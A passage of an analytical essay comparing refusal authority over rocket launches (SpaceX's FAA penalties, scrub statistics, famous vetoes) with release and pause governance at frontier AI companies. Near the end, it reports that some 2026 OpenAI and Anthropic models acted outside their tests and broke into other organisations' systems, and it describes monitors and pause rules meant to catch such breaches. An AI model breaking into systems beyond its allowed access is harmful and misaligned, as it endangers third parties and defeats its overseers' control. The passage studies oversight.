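SpaceX's complaint about the delay is stronger. The FAA approved the change on 20 August, 110 days after the first request, and SpaceX says the FAA never asked for further information. Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA* (2024) reports that the FAA's 150 licensing staff took an average of 151 days to decide on a new licence, and that the law allows 180. By that measure the FAA was not late, and SpaceX had given it only 47 days. But adding a control room and removing one poll should take much less time to review than a new rocket.

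The omitted poll probably had little safety value. An early poll gives more time to fix a problem, but a team that is not ready can still say so before fuelling, and the range could still stop the launch. The control room matters somewhat more, because a communications plan is meant to ensure that people can reach one another when something goes wrong, and the FAA gave its last warning before SN8 by phone.

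The FAA was slow, and its objection had little to do with danger, but SpaceX still overrode a binding refusal. SpaceX could have held the poll in a few minutes, from either control room, without anyone's approval. The precedent matters more than the poll, because if a company may treat a late answer as approval, the FAA can refuse only what it has enough staff to review on time, and the company decides which licence conditions are important.

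### The propellant farm

The FAA's third charge was that SpaceX used a new kerosene storage site that the FAA had not approved for a Falcon Heavy launch on 28 July 2023. SpaceX has a better defence against this charge, as Space Explored's *SpaceX claims the FAA did not stop it from breaking regulations* (2024) concluded. The range had approved the site, and SpaceX said the site reduced the risk to the public. In August the FAA granted a waiver to use it for a crewed launch, stating that this "would not jeopardize public health and safety".

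The FAA knew about the site before the July launch and had an official at a console. During the countdown it delivered a letter about the site, and SpaceX managers called the agency's leaders to object that sending it so late was unsafe. By SpaceX's account, the FAA leaders agreed and "did not direct SpaceX to stand down or pull its license". The FAA's enforcement letter does not include the call in its list of events. If SpaceX's account is accurate, the FAA could have vetoed the launch, chose not to, and then sought a penalty more than a year later.

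### The penalties and the replies

FAA (2024) announced the proposed penalties on 17 September 2024.

| Launch | What the FAA says SpaceX did | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, 18 June 2023 | Used a control room that its licence did not cover | $175,000 |
| Falcon 9, 18 June 2023 | Skipped the poll two hours before liftoff | $175,000 |
| Falcon Heavy, 28 July 2023 | Used an unapproved propellant farm | $283,009 |
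| Total | | $633,009 |

Musk called the announcement "More lawfare" and said that SpaceX would sue, according to *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for 'regulatory overreach'* (Einhorn, 2024). He also called for the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, to resign. Two days after the announcement, SpaceX published a letter to the leaders of the congressional committees that oversee the FAA, saying that it "forcefully rejects" the charges (Wall, 2024, *SpaceX blasts proposed FAA fines in complaint letter to Congress*). SpaceNews reported that SpaceX suggested a political motive in the letter, because the penalties came shortly after a House hearing on 10 September at which the FAA's launch office was criticized.

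SpaceX was also angry about the delay to Starship's fifth flight, which it said had been ready since early August. The FAA did not expect to finish its review until late November. At a House hearing on 24 September, Whitaker blamed part of the delay on SpaceX's failure to provide an updated sonic boom analysis, according to *FAA, SpaceX Spar Over Fines, Starship IFT-5 Delay* (2024). Tom Marotta, a former FAA employee who now runs a launch site company, told Payload that launch companies needed faster decisions regardless of what anyone thought of SpaceX or the politics.

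The penalties were trivial for SpaceX. It advertised a Falcon 9 launch for roughly $67 million in 2023, so the $350,000 the FAA sought for the June launch was about half of 1 percent of the price. At its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion (Moneywise, 2026), SpaceX takes in the total of $633,009 in about 18 minutes. The FAA could not have asked for much more, since the law capped the penalty for each violation at $283,009, or less than $850,000 for all three.

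In the 1990s, a scrub at the Cape could cost more than all three penalties together. A company has little financial reason to accept the certain cost of a delay now to avoid a possible fine of similar size a year later. Suspending SpaceX's licence would hurt the company far more, but the government depends on its rockets, as SpaceX pointed out to Congress.

The FAA gave SpaceX 30 days to respond to the penalties, and neither side appears to have announced a payment, a settlement or a withdrawal since. In April 2025, Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) still counted the $633,009 among the liabilities of Musk's companies. By then Musk was leading the Trump administration's effort to cut federal agencies, which is unlikely to have made the FAA more willing to collect. *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (Claypool, 2026), a review for the advocacy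 group Public Citizen, found that the administration had dropped a hiring discrimination case against SpaceX. The review's list of dropped cases does not include the FAA penalties, but the list is incomplete. The lawsuit that Musk promised does not seem to have been filed either.

### Faster licences since 2025

Since then the US government has largely sided with the complaint about speed. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry", which told agencies to streamline launch approvals. Falcon 9 moved from the old rules to Part 450 by the 9 March 2026 deadline. The FAA says Part 450 requires fewer approvals and lets one licence cover several vehicle configurations and launch sites. A company in SpaceX's position in June 2023 might now need fewer licence changes, but it would still have to follow the plans the FAA had accepted.

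In July 2026 the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 statutes, mostly environmental, for commercial space licences, according to Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026). In October it proposed five changes to Part 450 and published figures that help explain the delays. Six modifications to one licence had taken 10,747 hours of staff time in a year, and 13 modifications to another had taken 6,846, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). That is about 1,800 hours per modification for the first licence, or most of a working year for one person, and about 530 for the second.

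One of the October proposals concerns distant blast effects, the same kind of risk that was at issue with SN8. Companies would have to consider only places where people actually are, not places where they might be. This would probably not have cleared SN8, since the FAA was worried about existing homes.

The FAA made three more proposals in November 2026, two of which affect the power to destroy a rocket in flight. One would let companies switch off their flight-abort systems during certain phases of a mission, and the other would clarify when they must end a flight, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. The FAA set a deadline of 9 December for comments and plans a larger overhaul in 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026).

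The government wants 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and the Department of Transportation expects 10,000 a year by 2035. The FAA's earlier forecast was much lower, at 507 commercial operations in 2036, but even that many would put more pressure on the agency to approve launches quickly.

The FAA still grounds rockets after accidents. On 22 May 2026, during Starship's twelfth flight, the booster failed to relight all its planned engines and hit the water hard. The FAA had no reports of injuries or damage to public property, but it ruled the event a mishap and required SpaceX to complete an investigation before flying again (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026).

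## Which refusals held and which did not

SpaceX launched SN8 despite the FAA's refusal in December 2020, but seven months earlier it had called off a launch because of the weather. On 27 May it was about to launch astronauts for the first time, nobody had left for orbit from Kennedy Space Center in nine years, and President Trump had flown in to watch. News4Jax's *Who makes the call?* (2020) reported that the team scrubbed about 17 minutes before liftoff. IPS News' *The Air Force weather team that keeps canceling your rocket launches* quoted Captain Jason Fontenot, of the Air Force squadron that forecasts launch weather, who said the scrub hurt, but that when the weather breaks one of the "hard requirements" his forecasters can only pass on the news.

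NASA's engineers stopped the shuttle Discovery from launching on 19 February 2009. On the previous flight, a piece had broken off a valve that controls the flow of hydrogen gas. At the readiness review on 3 February, the engineering and safety organisations thought NASA needed to do much more work to justify launching on the planned date, according to NASA's *Getting to Yes* (2013). NASA had only twelve approved valves, three in each shuttle and three spares, and nobody had made any for years. Discovery launched on 15 March.

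The table puts these two launches beside the earlier cases.

| Launch | Who objected | In the programme? | Binding? | Written limit? | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo spacecraft destruct system, 1962–64 | The range | No | Yes, unless its superiors gave way | Yes | Race to the Moon | Held for two and a half years, then withdrawn |
| Atlas E, 1985 | Weather officer | Unclear | No | Yes, on winds | Protests from the launch team | Postponed; flew safely |
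| Challenger, 1986 | Contractor's engineers | Yes | No | None for the joints | Flight rate, a major customer | Managers reversed it; crew killed |
| Atlas-Centaur 67, 1987 | Nobody | – | – | Yes, but not on field readings | Unclear | Rocket lost |
| Discovery, 2006 | Chief engineer and head of safety | No | No | None that settled it | Shuttle's retirement in 2010 | Overruled; landed safely |
| Discovery, 2009 | Engineering and safety staff | No | No | None that settled it | Launch date 16 days away | Postponed; landed safely |
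| Ariane 5, 2018 | Nobody, though safety officers could have destroyed it | No | Yes | Yes | Seconds to decide | Flew on; no injuries |
| Crew Dragon, May 2020 | Weather officers | No | Yes | Yes | National audience | Postponed three days; flew safely |
| SN8, December 2020 | FAA | No | Yes | Yes | SpaceX's test schedule | Launched anyway; no injuries |
| Starship, April 2023 | Onboard computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in flight | Broke up late; no injuries |
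| Falcon 9, June 2023 | FAA | No | Yes | Yes | Launch date | Launched anyway; fine proposed |
| Starliner's return, 2024 | NASA engineers and technical authorities | Mostly no | No | None that settled it | Wish for two providers | Came back empty |
| Artemis II, 2026 | The range | No | Yes | Yes | Announced date, worsening forecast | Held until the repair |

Binding refusals held no more often than advisory ones. Of the five binding refusals given before a launch, two held, the range's superior withdrew one, and SpaceX ignored the other two. Three of the five advisory refusals held. These cases are few and happen to be ones that left good records, so they don't show that a veto is useless, but they do show that something besides legal force affected the outcomes.

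### Four explanations

Most of the refusals that held came from people outside the launch programme, but so did most of those that failed. The FAA does not answer to SpaceX, and O'Connor and Scolese did not answer to the shuttle's programme managers. Challenger is the only case with a clear objection from inside the programme, so the table can't show whether insiders' refusals fail more often.

An insider can refuse. Bob Sieck, who directed many shuttle launches, told an MIT class that the launch director's real job is "to say no when everybody else wants to go", according to a transcript published by MIT OpenCourseWare. He said that more than once, after his team had found a way round broken ground equipment, he gave them another 24 hours to think about it, and people across the control room groaned. He used to wonder whether someone would phone to say he no longer had the job, but nobody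 did. This is Sieck's own account, and it reflects well on him. He also described a predecessor who pushed people until they gave in, so a launch director's willingness to say no seems to depend a lot on who has the job.

The FAA was also independent, but unlike the range, it cannot physically stop a launch. This difference is consistent with all five binding refusals, but it is easy to find a pattern that fits five cases.

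The weather officers in 2020 had a written limit to support their refusal, and so did the range in 2026. But SN8 flew in violation of a written limit, and the Ariane 5 almost certainly crossed one while officers who could have destroyed it watched. The engineers who won in 2009 and 2024 had no limit that settled the question. Atlas-Centaur 67 shows that people may also stop looking for problems once the listed limits are met.

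Limits help because an engineer who sees a violation doesn't have to win an argument. Sieck said that on the shuttle, nobody could propose changing a critical limit in the last five minutes of the countdown, even with a good explanation for the odd reading.

**Whether information reached the person who decided** explains Challenger better than anything else in the table. It also explains the Apollo 13 accident, in which Sieck had a part. Before the flight, his team couldn't drain the liquid oxygen from one of the spacecraft's tanks, so they boiled it off with the tank's heaters. When the temperature went above the top of the gauge, Sieck stopped the test. The managers and the people who had built the tank told him to carry on, because a thermostat would cut the power if the tank got too hot. They did not know that his team had turned the supply up to about twice the voltage the thermostat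 could handle. The thermostat welded shut, the heat burned the insulation off the wires, and the tank exploded on the way to the Moon.

Sieck's refusal had worked, but he withdrew it because experts who lacked one number reassured him. Informing the decision-maker is not enough, however. Griffin heard the whole case against flying in 2006 and approved the launch anyway. An FAA inspector told SpaceX's control room on an open line that launching SN8 would break the licence, and SpaceX launched anyway.

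Refusals were easier to accept when they caused little disruption, but that doesn't fully explain which ones held. NASA could bring Starliner home empty because the astronauts had another ride, and the 2009 delay lasted a few weeks. Waiting a day would also have caused little disruption for SN8, and Thiokol's managers could have asked for a few hours on a morning that was due to get warmer. Thiokol's refusal was harder to accept because its 53°F limit would have applied to every later winter launch, which is why Mulloy complained about waiting until April.

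Thirteen launches are too few to separate these four explanations. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, even without counting the pressure or the people involved.

### How often launches are scrubbed

The record of ordinary countdowns is far larger, and refusals in it are routine. Cates's *Space Shuttle Launch Probability Analysis* reports that the shuttle needed 250 attempts to fly 135 times, so about 54 percent of attempts ended in a launch.

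Bellue, Boyd and colleagues counted 494 countdowns for all rockets on the Eastern Range between October 1988 and August 2000 (*Shuttle Weather Support from Design to Launch to Return to Flight*). Of these, 173 ended in an on-time launch, 146 in a late launch and 175 in a scrub.

| Cause | Late launch | Scrub | Share that became a scrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50 | 89 | 64% |
| User | 60 | 74 | 55% |
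| Range equipment or safety | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| Total | 146 | 175 | 55% |

The range caused a delay or scrub in about one countdown in ten, and in three-quarters of those countdowns the rocket still flew. Artemis II, where the range said "no-go" and engineers then fixed the problem, was therefore typical. Range refusals rarely prevent a launch that day, which probably helps explain why teams accept them. This also means the range's authority has been severely tested less often than its reputation suggests.

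*Space Weather Support to Launch* (Winters, 2015) gives a higher scrub rate, 45 percent of countdowns from 1988 to mid-2015, with weather causing nearly half of the scrubs. If the range ran about as many countdowns after 2000 as before, more than half of the later ones must have been scrubbed. That seems high, so the two counts may be based on different definitions of a countdown.

The shuttle's on-time rate also depends on the definition used. An Associated Press analysis, described in CBS News' *For Space Shuttle, Delays Are Typical*, found that 47 of the first 118 missions, or 40 percent, launched on the day NASA had originally scheduled. Cates found that just over half launched on the first attempt. The figures differ because a launch date can slip for weeks before any countdown begins. NASA counted a scrub only if it had fuelled the shuttle, according to *The History of Shuttle Launch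 Delays*.

Technical faults caused over half of the shuttle's delays, and weather caused about a third. The technical share fell from 73 percent in 1981–85 to 38 percent in 2000–06, partly because engineers got to know the vehicle. Flights to the space station also had only minutes a day in which to launch, so a passing cloud was more likely to cause a delay.

Scrubs also clustered in certain missions. If every attempt had an independent 46 percent chance of being scrubbed, about 4 percent of missions would have needed more than four attempts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scrub a Dub Dub* puts the actual figure at almost one in ten. Some faults probably remained after the first repair.

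SpaceX does not seem to publish a comparable figure for Falcon 9, the rocket that now launches most often. The weather squadron at the Cape supported 109 launches in the year to September 2025, according to Patrick Space Force Base's *Record Launch Year Propels 45th Weather Squadron to Top Honors*. At the 35 percent scrub rate of the 1990s, there would have been about 59 scrubs along with those launches. The true number is probably lower, since SpaceX has flown Falcon 9 hundreds of times.

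### What a scrub costs

NASA put the cost of cancelling a shuttle launch after fuelling at up to $1.2 million, of which Smithsonian Magazine attributes $500,000 to lost propellant and $700,000 to staff. *Space shuttle delays cost NASA 4.5 million dollars* (AFP, 2009) quotes a NASA spokesman's lower figure of about $1 million per scrub. *Public pays 73k for Congress trip* (Fox News) reports that NASA put the cost of an earlier scrub at $616,000.

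Maier's *Weather Impacts on Space Launch Operations at the United States Eastern Range* counted 406 attempts at 266 missions across the whole range from October 1988. Weather delayed 116 of the attempts, 72 of them by at least a day. The delays cost more than $40 million in total, or roughly $350,000 each on average. High-altitude winds were the leading cause, closely followed by lightning.

At $1 million each, scrubs pay for themselves if about one in 160 saves a rocket and satellite as expensive as those lost in 1987. The case for scrubbing is much stronger when a crew is aboard. This calculation leaves out the cost to a company of falling behind its rivals, and NASA's estimates are for the shuttle, which had a very large launch team.

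### The accidents that did not happen

Nobody knows how often a scrub saves a rocket, because the rocket never flies with the fault. After Challenger broke up, a presidential commission questioned those involved and published their testimony, but a scrub usually leaves no record except a later launch date. The extra weather balloon at Vandenberg in 1985 was an exception, because its data showed that the winds would have destroyed the rocket.

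Outsiders tend to notice what a scrubbed launch costs. Fox News reported NASA's $616,000 scrub in a story about the public cost of flying members of Congress to Florida for the launch. But Congressman Sherwood Boehlert called the same scrub "a NASA success story" because NASA had found the problem before launch.

Because of this bias, the comparison table exaggerates how often refusals fail. A commission investigates an overruled objection that precedes a disaster, while an objection that a manager quietly accepts gets only a line in a log. The table also exaggerates how often overruled objectors turn out to be right. Thiokol's teleconference is famous because Challenger was lost the next morning. If the seals had held, few people would know about it, and there may well have been similar calls before launches that went fine. STS-121 is in the table only because the dissenters signed their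 names and NASA published their reasons.

Maier reports no weather-caused failures in those 266 missions and takes this as validation of the weather service. It is good evidence, but if the true risk were 1 in 90 per mission, 266 missions would still pass without a loss about 5 percent of the time. The record also doesn't show how many losses there would have been if the 72 launches postponed for a day or more had gone ahead.

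Investigators could reduce the bias by studying some scrubs as they study accidents, to find out what would have happened if the team had launched. The balloon in 1985 showed this by luck. Engineers can sometimes find out on purpose by testing the suspect part to failure.

### Why people stay silent

Sieck called the mood before a launch "launch fever". Most people in the control room had been awake for 10 to 12 hours and would have to come back and do it again if anything went wrong. NASA asked the crew as a formality, but Sieck thought they were the last people anyone should ask, since they would say yes whatever was happening.

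Solomon Asch's psychology experiments in the 1950s tested some of the same pressures, though not in launch teams, and their format resembled a roll call. He seated one student in a group whose other members were secretly working for him, and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. The 123 students gave that answer 37 percent of the time in those rounds, although people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the students never did. When just one other person gave the right answer, conformity fell by about three-quarters.

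Engineers may be less susceptible to group pressure. In 1980 Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer repeated the experiment with 33 British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, who together went along with the group only once in 396 chances. But the students were comparing lines on a card, which has an obvious right answer, unlike predicting how a rubber seal will behave at 31°F.

Silence can also change what people believe. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it within six minutes. When two other people in the room, both working for the experimenters, ignored the smoke, only 1 student in 10 reported it. Many who didn't report it had decided that the smoke wasn't dangerous. If the same thing happens on a launch team, some people who say "go"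 sincerely mean it, partly because nobody else looks worried.

Fear of the boss is a simpler explanation, and there is evidence for it. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a paper published in 2003, and 85 percent could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. The sample was small, and a single occasion in a whole career was enough to be counted.

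The closest match to a launch decision is in hospitals, where an anaesthetist can refuse to start an operation that a surgeon wants to perform. David Gaba, Steven Howard and Bonnie Jump surveyed anaesthetists in California in 1994. Of those who replied, 49 percent had seen pressure on an anaesthetist compromise a patient's safety, and 30 percent had felt strong or intense pressure from surgeons to go ahead with a case that they themselves wanted to cancel. Fewer than half of those surveyed replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so.

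Asch's result with a single ally seems the most useful for launches. Thiokol's engineers had one another as allies during the caucus, but none of them spoke up when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. If a colleague at Marshall had backed them on the open line, it might have made a difference. A written limit may work similarly, since an engineer who cites one is no longer objecting alone.

### Do polls catch problems?

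Most shuttle delays arose before the final poll. Only a little more than a quarter came during the three-day countdown, according to the AP analysis. Sieck gives an example of a problem that was settled before the poll. The day before a launch in the early 1980s, a message arrived from a tyre manufacturer that had found blemishes in a batch that included two of the orbiter's tyres. Changing them would have taken a couple of months. The orbiter's project manager raised the problem at the meeting to decide whether to fuel the tank, and engineers went through test data for about eight hours before concluding that the tyres were safe.

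There is little direct evidence in favour of the final poll. In a web forum question, *Speak now or forever hold your launch?*, dmd (2021) asked whether anyone had ever said "no-go" in the roll call because the team had ignored an earlier objection. According to the best answer, a "no-go" at that point would be very unusual but seemed to have happened at least once on the shuttle. That is hearsay, but it fits Artemis II, where the controller reported a clear board before the poll began. The polls before Atlas-Centaur 67 and the Ariane 5 flight of 2018 missed errors that nobody had been asked to look for.

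On 18 August 1994, the shuttle Endeavour's launch stopped 1.9 seconds before liftoff, the closest any shuttle came to leaving the ground before an abort, according to AmericaSpace's *‘I Wouldn’t Call it Fear’* (2014). The engines were already running and the computers had switched to their software for the climb. No go/no-go poll could have found the fault that stopped the launch, because it appeared only when the engines started.

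A poll may still bring out problems before it is held. On space station missions, the shuttle's countdown clock stopped for almost an hour at the nine-minute mark so that everyone could review their data before answering. People who know they will have to say "go" aloud on a recorded line have a reason to check again and raise doubts while there is still time to deal with them. The published scrub statistics can't show how often this happens, because they record whether the cause was weather, the rocket or the range, but not who noticed the problem or whether the coming poll prompted them to speak.

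## Who can stop the release of a frontier AI model

An AI company can release a new model to the public without approval from anyone outside the company. The company tests the model, writes reports about it and decides whether to release it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this a "go/no-go" decision in its rules, which assign it to one person.

Before a company decides whether to release a model, it has usually decided whether its own staff may use it. Employees use new models to write code and run experiments, often with access to internal systems. Some of the dangers that worry AI companies, such as a model breaking into other computers, can arise at that stage, so it matters whether the power to block a model covers internal use as well as public release.

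### OpenAI: a chief executive with advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It sets two levels of capability for each. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model would create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

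OpenAI staff first run automated tests, with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, which can decide that the model is below the threshold, ask for deeper research, or decide that the model has crossed it. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends for or against release. Unlike a violated launch limit, which stops a countdown, a test score does not automatically stop a release, because the group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

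The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve for a year at a time. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore can't block a release by refusing or delaying.

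OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore have to expect staff to find out. Outsiders would know less, since OpenAI may redact what it publishes. It did not name the group's members in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

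OpenAI's rules also let it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

At OpenAI, only the board can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the board's Safety and Security Committee since September 2024, when Altman left it. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

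This is a binding veto, the only clear one in OpenAI's arrangements. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used it. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press, citing confidentiality. The committee also depends on the company's managers for much of its information. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promises briefings to the full board, but the people giving them choose what to include.

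In November 2023, in its one public confrontation with Altman, OpenAI's board fired him, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. The dispute was not about a particular release, but it could make directors more hesitant to halt one.

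OpenAI has extended its safety rules to internal use in stages. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers AI agents that only employees use if the agents are a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with new laws, and it applies to public releases and only "in some cases" to internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews would cover most of the internal use that the earlier rules left out. But OpenAI does not say who carries out the reviews, only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the results.

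Accounts also conflict on who now does the testing that the group relies on. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists.

### Anthropic: a promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a stronger promise in 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On paper this worked like a launch commit criterion, because the rule would stop the company without anyone having to persuade it to stop.

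The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. This officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. They had to tell the board before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, but they did not need a board vote.

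Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has something close to a veto, because a release needs the signatures of both the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the post has gone to insiders. Jared Kaplan, who took over in 2024, is a co-founder and the chief scientist, so he has as much reason as Amodei to want Anthropic's models to succeed.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety "roadmap" and regular risk reports, with a section on external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

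Kaplan defended the change to TIME, arguing that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, because if a careful company stops alone, the most capable models will come from less careful ones, and the public may be no safer. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Limiting the promise to times when the company has a comfortable lead makes it much easier to keep.

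Under the old policy, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes and the board approved them, after consulting the trust that appoints most of its directors. The people the rule was supposed to stop could therefore remove it, just as Mulloy could lift his own launch constraint on the shuttle. Anthropic removed the rule openly and well before any particular release, which is much better than a last-minute waiver. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps changing, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

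### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allowed general release of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability only after a "corporate governance body" had accepted the argument that it was safe. A revision that September extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The default is stronger than OpenAI's, because the release should not happen if the body does nothing. But the body's members are Google's own people, and the framework gives outsiders no say.

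The February rule also depended on when a model reached "general availability", and a company can release a model to the public as a preview before then. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later.

Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff assess a model and recommend whether to deploy it, and executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. The executives who approve releases would also have to declare the pause.

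Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, lets senior managers decide a model's risk level. If they class it as "high" risk, Meta will not release it, but a small research team may keep using it. If they class it as "critical", Meta will stop developing it. To count as critical, a model must "uniquely" enable one of the catastrophes Meta lists. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's would presumably not qualify, so Meta could develop more dangerous models as its competitors released them.

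The table compares the five companies' rules. Anthropic's are from the 2025 version of its policy, and those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta are also from 2025.

| Company | Who decides | Who else can refuse | Does that refusal bind? | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group; board committee | The group's does not; the committee's does | Covered in part, more fully since November 2026 |
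| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, as the chief executive's employer | Yes, if the board acts | Covered |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | No outsider | – | Large deployments, for some risks |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | No outsider | – | Mainly through the promise to pause development |
| Meta | Senior managers | No outsider | – | A "high" risk model may stay in use by researchers |

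At most of these companies, the same people can approve or block a release. OpenAI's board committee is the exception, but less is known about its actions than about those of the other companies' decision-makers.

### Bing in India and a week for GPT-4o

The earliest known test of such a body came in late 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's models before Microsoft used them. Microsoft then tried out a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, using an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

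Microsoft made the decision without asking the safety board. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. A review body has to control something the project needs, such as access to the model, or the project can bypass it.

OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test from Altman. In *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of him, Keach Hagey writes that an employee stopped a director after a board meeting and asked whether the board knew about the safety breach in India, which Altman had not mentioned at the meeting. Helen Toner, one of the directors who later voted to fire him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She had an interest in justifying the firing, but a board needs a more reliable way to learn of safety breaches than an employee stopping a director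 after a meeting.

With GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI followed its process but gave it very little time. The company wanted to announce the model on 13 May, a day before Google's developer conference. Employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week and had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. One said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

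OpenAI's leaders decided to release GPT-4o, as the rules of the time allowed. Those rules barred the release of any model rated above "medium" risk, so the testers could have stopped the release if they had found enough risk in a week. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that an analysis done after the release had found the model above OpenAI's limit for persuasion, but OpenAI's published assessment rated it "medium". If the Journal's sources were right, the limit failed because nobody had time to measure the risk properly.

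The next version of the framework, in April 2025, no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI explained that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle it through its rules on political use. That may be a sensible division of work, but it means a finding like the one the Journal described could no longer block a release under the framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* covered the change amid reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

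### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

During 2026, several OpenAI and Anthropic models acted outside the tests their developers had set, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI responded by stopping work several times before public release, at stages the older rules had barely covered.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended employees' access to a model trained for very long tasks. A few staff had been using it, and it had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests. Giving a model to a few people first limits the damage when the tests are incomplete, provided someone is watching and can withdraw it.

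A bigger pause followed. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, one type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

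Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any of its development over safety. It reported that the *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to pause once a model reached the Critical level. The written rule therefore seems to have had some effect, though OpenAI denied reacting to any one incident. In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, but in August 2026 it was still promising the revision.

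The pause was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards required at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had set the threshold, measured the model against it and judged the safeguards sufficient.

One of OpenAI's August rules gives people well below the chief executive the power to pause a model's training or testing. If automated monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a model might keep running for about an hour after detection.

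That rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the range did with its destruct link before Artemis II. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it monitors. The word "expected" weakens the rule, because OpenAI has not explained what happens if a research manager with a deadline disagrees with the security team at minute 29.

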